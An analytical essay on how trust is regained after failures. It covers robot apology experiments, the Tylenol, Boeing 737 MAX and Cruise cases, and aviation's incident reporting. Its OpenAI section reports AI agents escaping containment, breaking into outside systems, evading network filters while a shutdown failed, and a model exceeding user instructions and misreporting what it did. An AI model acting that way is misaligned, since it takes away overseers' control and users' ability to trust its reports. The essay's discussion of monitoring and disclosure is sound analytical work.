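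This fits the distinction between confidence and trust. An error is a sign of poor performance, but a partner who admits it may still share our aims. When a partner explains that it put the mission ahead of our safety, we learn that its priorities differ from ours, and a more detailed explanation would only make that clearer.

Explaining a choice can still help if people approve of the reason. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 participants played a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help them halfway through. The robot told half of them only "I'm busy", and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

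| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, but the group that heard the reason regained nearly all of it by the end. The other group regained about half, presumably because the robot went back to helping them. But on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 in the group that heard the reason, nearly as much as the 6.4-point fall in the other. The explanation may therefore have helped less than the ratings during the game suggest.

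Promising to do better is a risky way to repair trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with robots. In one, a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. If this also holds for companies, a promise is a good way for a company to regain trust only if it can keep the promise. For example, a bank needs a much better AI agent to promise customers that an error will never happen again than to promise them a refund if it does.

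In their own experiment, Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Trust fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in three different ways. This is sensible, because one recurring fault is easier to watch for, and several different faults suggest there may be more. Participants also rated robots more highly if the robots acknowledged their failures. But the robots most aware of their failures also corrected some of them, so part of their advantage may have come from doing the job better.

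### A trust curve, measured step by step

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) followed 30 students as they built a small wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot. In one task the robot fetched bricks, and in the other it counted those left in storage. It displayed a happy face after each success, and after each failure it displayed a sad one, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

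| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | not measured separately |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, the success raised trust by 11.2 points and the failure lowered it by 19.5, much as Slovic would have expected. The share of the loss that participants regained after the apology was

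(65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (76.5 − 57.0) = 44%.

The share for counting was 38%. We cannot tell how much of this the apology caused, because every participant received one. Some trust might have returned anyway as the annoyance faded, and participants may have guessed from the apology what the researchers hoped to see.

On the individual questions, agreement that the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 after it failed to deliver. After the apology, ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. Most of the recovery in the total score therefore came from the robot seeming friendly again, which has little to do with whether it will deliver the next brick.

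These experiments are a poor guide to what happens after a serious incident. Webb's firefighting game lasted about 20 minutes and Naderi's sessions no more than two hours, and nobody risked money or injury. A company that apologises may expose itself to lawsuits, so its apology could be stronger evidence that it means to change than a robot's scripted apology is. Companies can also dismiss managers, pay victims and open their records to inspectors, which a laboratory robot cannot do.

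### When repair does harm

Researchers usually count a repair attempt as a success if trust rises afterward. But higher trust helps a customer only if she trusted the agent too little before, and it can cost her money if she was right to be wary.

Suppose that a shopping agent gets 20 of every 1,000 purchases wrong, and that customers catch every mistake in the purchases they check. After a well-known failure, they check 80% of purchases, so about four mistakes get through. The company then publishes a moving apology but doesn't change the software. Customers relax and check only 40%, so about 12 mistakes get through. Most trust repair experiments measure whether trust recovers. By that measure the apology succeeded, even though it tripled the number of mistakes that cost customers money.

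Such an apology also provides no evidence that the agent is reliable, because the company can program a reliable agent and an unreliable one to apologise in the same words. Too much trust can be dangerous when the stakes are higher. Naderi and colleagues cite studies of emergency evacuations in which people sometimes followed robots that had proved unreliable.

An explanation can be more useful because it tells people what to watch for. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, one robot said that it had not fully closed its gripper, so a person who heard this would know to watch the next grasp and could relax about the rest. The bank could likewise tell customers that its agent had obeyed an instruction hidden in a product review and would now ask before paying any shop they had not used before. If the bank had no fix yet, it could advise them to approve every purchase themselves. That message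 would probably lower their trust in the agent, but it would protect their money.

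## How organisations have regained or lost trust after incidents

Outside the laboratory, companies have had mixed success in regaining trust. Johnson & Johnson won back most of its customers after a poisoning in 1982. Boeing got its 737 MAX flying again after two crashes. The driverless taxi company Cruise never recovered from a single crash. OpenAI started trying to regain trust only a few months ago.

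### Tylenol and an outside culprit

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol that someone had poisoned with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson's headquarters learned of the deaths on 30 September, when a newspaper reporter called. According to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), the company at first denied that its plant used any cyanide. Executives learned later that day that a laboratory next to the plant used it to test raw materials, and the press office corrected the statement the next morning. By then the company also had good evidence that its factories were not to blame. The poisoned capsules came from plants in two states, but the victims all lived around Chicago, so the tampering had almost certainly happened there.

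The chairman, James Burke, wanted to recall the capsules. The FBI advised against a hasty recall because it might encourage the poisoner, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that it could cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA changed its mind a day later, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California. The company recalled 31 million bottles at a cost of about $100 million, and in November it unveiled a package with three seals.

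Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 37% to 7% but was back at 30% a year later, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Knowledge at Wharton's *Tylenol and the Legacy of J&J's James Burke* puts the starting share at 35%. The brand had therefore regained between 81% and 86% of its old share, a much better recovery than the company's first surveys had suggested. In those surveys, 87% of Tylenol users realised that the maker was not responsible for the deaths, but 61% said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again, and 50% said the same about the tablets, which had not been poisoned.

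Business schools still teach the case, but it was an unusually easy one. The deaths gave little evidence of how carefully Johnson & Johnson made medicine, so the truth helped the company. Wake Forest University's *Marketing Professor Sheri Bridges Weighs in on Drug Recall Practices* describes how Burke went on television and presented the company as the victim of a madman. The remedy also addressed the public's fear, because customers could check the seals themselves before taking a capsule. An AI company whose own agent has broken into someone's computers cannot blame an outsider, and it has no equally simple safeguard to show its customers.

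In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a bottle with the new seals, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling any capsules over the counter. The company did not always behave as well as it had in 1982. In 2009 contractors for its subsidiary went from shop to shop buying up faulty packets of another painkiller, Motrin, under instructions not to mention a recall. Anyone who trusted the company then because of its conduct in 1982 would have been relying on a 27-year-old record.

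### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automated system, MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Few pilots knew about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

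In its first advice to airlines, Boeing reminded pilots of an existing procedure for a similar fault but did not name MCAS. The company described the system to airlines within two weeks, and American pilots complained that nobody had told them about it. In late November Boeing assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

A few days later the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), privately estimated that without a repair the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and that they would fly for up to 45 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and its own figures suggest why. With an average of about 300 aircraft in service for the next 14 weeks (0.27 years), the expected number of crashes was only about

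15 × (300 × 0.27) ÷ (4,800 × 45) ≈ 0.0056,

or less than a 1% chance of even one. At the end of those 14 weeks, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same system misfired, killing 157 people. Either the FAA had been very unlucky or, much more probably, it had underestimated the danger. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019.

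China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States did so two days later. The US ban lasted 20 months. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compares both sensors and cannot keep overriding the pilot, and regulators required pilots to train in a simulator. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the aircraft's approval and criticised both Boeing and the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

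In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the 737 MAX resumed US passenger flights in December 2020, more than half of Americans, after reading about the plane's safety problems, said they would be unlikely to fly on one. Airlines were less hesitant and ordered more than 700 in 2021. But passengers were still wary. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. The travel site Kayak, which lets people exclude aircraft models from a search, reported that use of its 737 MAX filter rose about fifteenfold. This is better evidence than a poll, because people who use the filter may have to accept a worse flight. But a fifteenfold rise from a very low level may still leave few people using it.

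The 2024 fault had nothing to do with MCAS. Passengers could reasonably take the missing bolts as a sign of how Boeing ran its factories and become wary of the whole model again, but those who thought the panel showed that the 2020 repair had failed were probably mistaken.

### Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

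Someone else had caused the initial collision, so Cruise had nearly as good a defence as Johnson & Johnson until its taxi moved off again and dragged the pedestrian. Cruise's first account to journalists ended with the car braking, and the company kept giving that account after it knew about the dragging. The next day, its staff played a video of the crash in meetings with regulators, but poor internet connections disrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had misrepresented how safe its cars were.

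Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders. A law firm hired by Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the department. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and an expectation that the video would need no explanation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

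Cruise resumed some driving in other cities with a person at the wheel, but it had still not gone back to carrying passengers without a driver when GM stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business in a crowded market. That may be true, so Cruise's incomplete account of the incident did not necessarily end the business. But it did set the company back a year, during which its main competitor, Waymo, doubled its paid rides from 50,000 to 100,000 a week between May and August 2024. Many passengers and regulators evidently distinguished between the two companies, even though many Americans remained afraid of self-driving cars.

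### OpenAI after its agents escaped

OpenAI has taken some expensive steps since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it tightened security (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

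The new controls soon failed to contain a research model. On 20 September the model, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot to help it answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch.

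On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October (CNA (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately report what it had done (IANS (2026), *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*). For the woman with the coat, that would mean an agent that buys something she did not ask for and misreports the purchase.

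The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are under control. Aviation and nuclear power use them, and OpenAI wants something similar before it continues any major run of this kind of training. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings previously unseen behaviour. If outsiders are allowed to read a safety case, they can challenge each step of the argument instead of having to accept or reject the overall claim that the system is safe.

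In November OpenAI described its new controls in a post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI admits that a more capable model might still break through these controls, and promises further incident reports and independent assessments.

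The 35-second figure is more useful than most reassurances because an outsider could test it. If an inspector ordered a halt at 100 unannounced moments and it worked every time, the inspector could be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 3% of the time (2.996 ÷ 100, the calculation used for Waymo's fatal crashes). That would be an improvement on 20 September, but it would only cover what happens after someone gives the order, not how often monitoring misses a misbehaving model.

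It is also hard to say how much OpenAI gave up by pausing, and so how strongly the pauses suggest it was sincere. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that in September the company was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If the pauses freed up capacity for paying customers, OpenAI may have given up less than it seemed to. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain in this way, although a company also has a selfish reason not to sell an agent that misreports its own work.

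None of this shows yet whether people trust OpenAI more or less than they did in July. The closest poll, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), covers AI in general. It found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% in early October. The balance of opinion improved by ten points, but if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could produce a shift of about eight, so the improvement may be real but small. It came too soon to reflect the measures OpenAI described in November, and people who like AI more may not trust the company more. Strong demand for OpenAI's products shows only that people use them.

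### Comparing the four responses

| | Tylenol | 737 MAX | Cruise | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the main facts came out | Within days | MCAS within two weeks, the FAA's estimate after a year | After about three weeks | Hugging Face within days, other incidents after weeks or months |
| Who investigated | Police, the FBI and the FDA | Accident investigators, foreign regulators and Congress | Regulators, prosecutors and a law firm the company hired | METR and Redwood Research, within limits OpenAI set, and the US Senate |
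| Costly action | A $100 million recall | 20 months on the ground and a $2.5 billion settlement | All driverless cars withdrawn, leaders dismissed | Training paused and a model shelved |
| What outsiders can check | The seals on a bottle | Flight and accident records | Crash reports, but no driverless service afterwards | Mainly what OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Later trust or use | Most of its market share within a year | Strong orders, but wary passengers in 2024 | No return to driverless service | No clear measure yet |

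How much a company gave up does not explain whether it regained trust. Cruise withdrew its whole driverless fleet and lost its leadership, and still failed. It acted after regulators had caught it omitting information, so the measures revealed little about what it would have done unprompted. Johnson & Johnson's recall was more informative because Burke argued for it before the FDA agreed.

Full disclosure doesn't explain recovery either. Boeing concealed more than Cruise did, and 346 people died, yet airlines soon wanted its aircraft again. Boeing had one advantage over Cruise, because regulators in several countries examined the repaired MAX and had their own reasons to avoid being wrong a second time. China, the first country to ground the MAX, did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, so its approval was not automatic.

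OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. Its agents got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, but the company did not tell the authorities until September, according to TechSpot. Under a procedure announced that month, it aims to publicly disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, Fried and Sabin report. Complex cases involving other organisations have no such deadline, even though these may be the cases in which outsiders most need to protect themselves.

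### Other reasons why customers come back

Customers may return because they have forgotten an incident, however well or badly the company behaved. Many passengers never check which aircraft they will fly on, and pollsters had to remind people of the MAX's history before asking about it. The jump in Kayak searches suggests that the fear had faded but not disappeared. Another fault can immediately make these customers worry again.

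Some customers have no good alternative. An airline that wanted to switch from the MAX to a similar Airbus would have waited years for delivery, and a passenger who wanted to avoid the MAX might have had to pay more or fly at an inconvenient time. Orders and ticket sales therefore overstate how much people trusted Boeing. Tylenol's recovery is better evidence of trust, because competitors sold the same active ingredient on the same shelf. But Johnson & Johnson also used advertising and coupons to win customers back, and sent more than 2,000 salespeople to ask doctors and pharmacists to recommend the tablets (Moore). We therefore can't determine from Tylenol's market share how many people bought it because they felt safe and how many because they liked the price.

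A safety measure that the law requires is weak evidence of a company's good intentions, but it can still be strong evidence of safety. In November 1982 the FDA ordered the makers of most over-the-counter medicines to use tamper-resistant packaging, so within months Tylenol's competitors had to do what Johnson & Johnson was already doing. Similarly, regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, so Boeing could not have chosen to keep it flying. A passenger who cares only about safety has no reason to prefer a voluntary repair to a compulsory one, and may well prefer the compulsory one, because the company cannot quietly drop it once press coverage fades.

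Lecturers also teach Tylenol because the brand recovered, so the case cannot show how often candour pays.

### How aviation makes reassurance checkable

Airline passengers rarely have to decide whether to believe a manufacturer, because other institutions check its claims. Under rules that most countries accept through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, the country where an accident happens investigates it. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built also take part. Investigators aim to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts.

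In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because investigators may have to criticise the department's regulator. The board can demand documents and publishes its findings, but it cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. Manufacturers and airlines lend it technical staff because they know the equipment best, but they may not send lawyers. Flight recorders collect data whether or not it reflects well on the company, and outsiders can compare the investigators' conclusions with that data.

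Such investigations can reach conclusions that embarrass everyone involved. Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, a wrongly set replacement sensor and faults in the airline's maintenance records. A report that criticises several parties is more credible than one that clears whoever paid for it.

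Accidents are rare, so the aviation industry also collects reports of near-accidents. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

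In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asked NASA to run it, because pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could fine them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes or hazards. NASA removes their names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database. The FAA agrees not to penalise most people who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because people choose whether to send them, but they can reveal hazards that nobody has thought to measure.

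These institutions did not prevent the crash of the Ethiopian flight. In November 2018, between the two crashes, an American captain used the reporting system to call the MAX's manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The complaint was correct, but it changed nothing before the second crash. The final report on the Lion Air crash came out seven months after the Ethiopian one. Independent investigation is slow, so somebody also needs the power to stop a system while investigators are still working.

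AI has the beginnings of a similar arrangement, but the companies control much of it. At OpenAI, any employee can report suspected misbehaviour by a model, and those who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them (Fried and Sabin). This is better than no procedure, but it resembles United's internal warning more than NASA's database. Researchers at other companies may never hear about the problem, and the procedure gives employees no other place to take a complaint about senior leadership.

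METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate Boeing without the company's consent. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), Jackson and Ford call the limits of METR's investigation "terrifying". This is a fair criticism of the arrangement but not of the investigators.

OpenAI has itself asked for some of the missing rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory federal requirements on independent assessment and incident reporting. He also wants the law to require companies to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models have broken into. OpenAI now also supports four California bills, including one on the independence of AI auditors, and Lehane acknowledges that the company had not previously endorsed some of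 them. This change of position is modest evidence of sincerity. If such rules become law, their value will depend less on OpenAI's motives than on whether assessors can choose what to examine and publish what they find without the company's consent.
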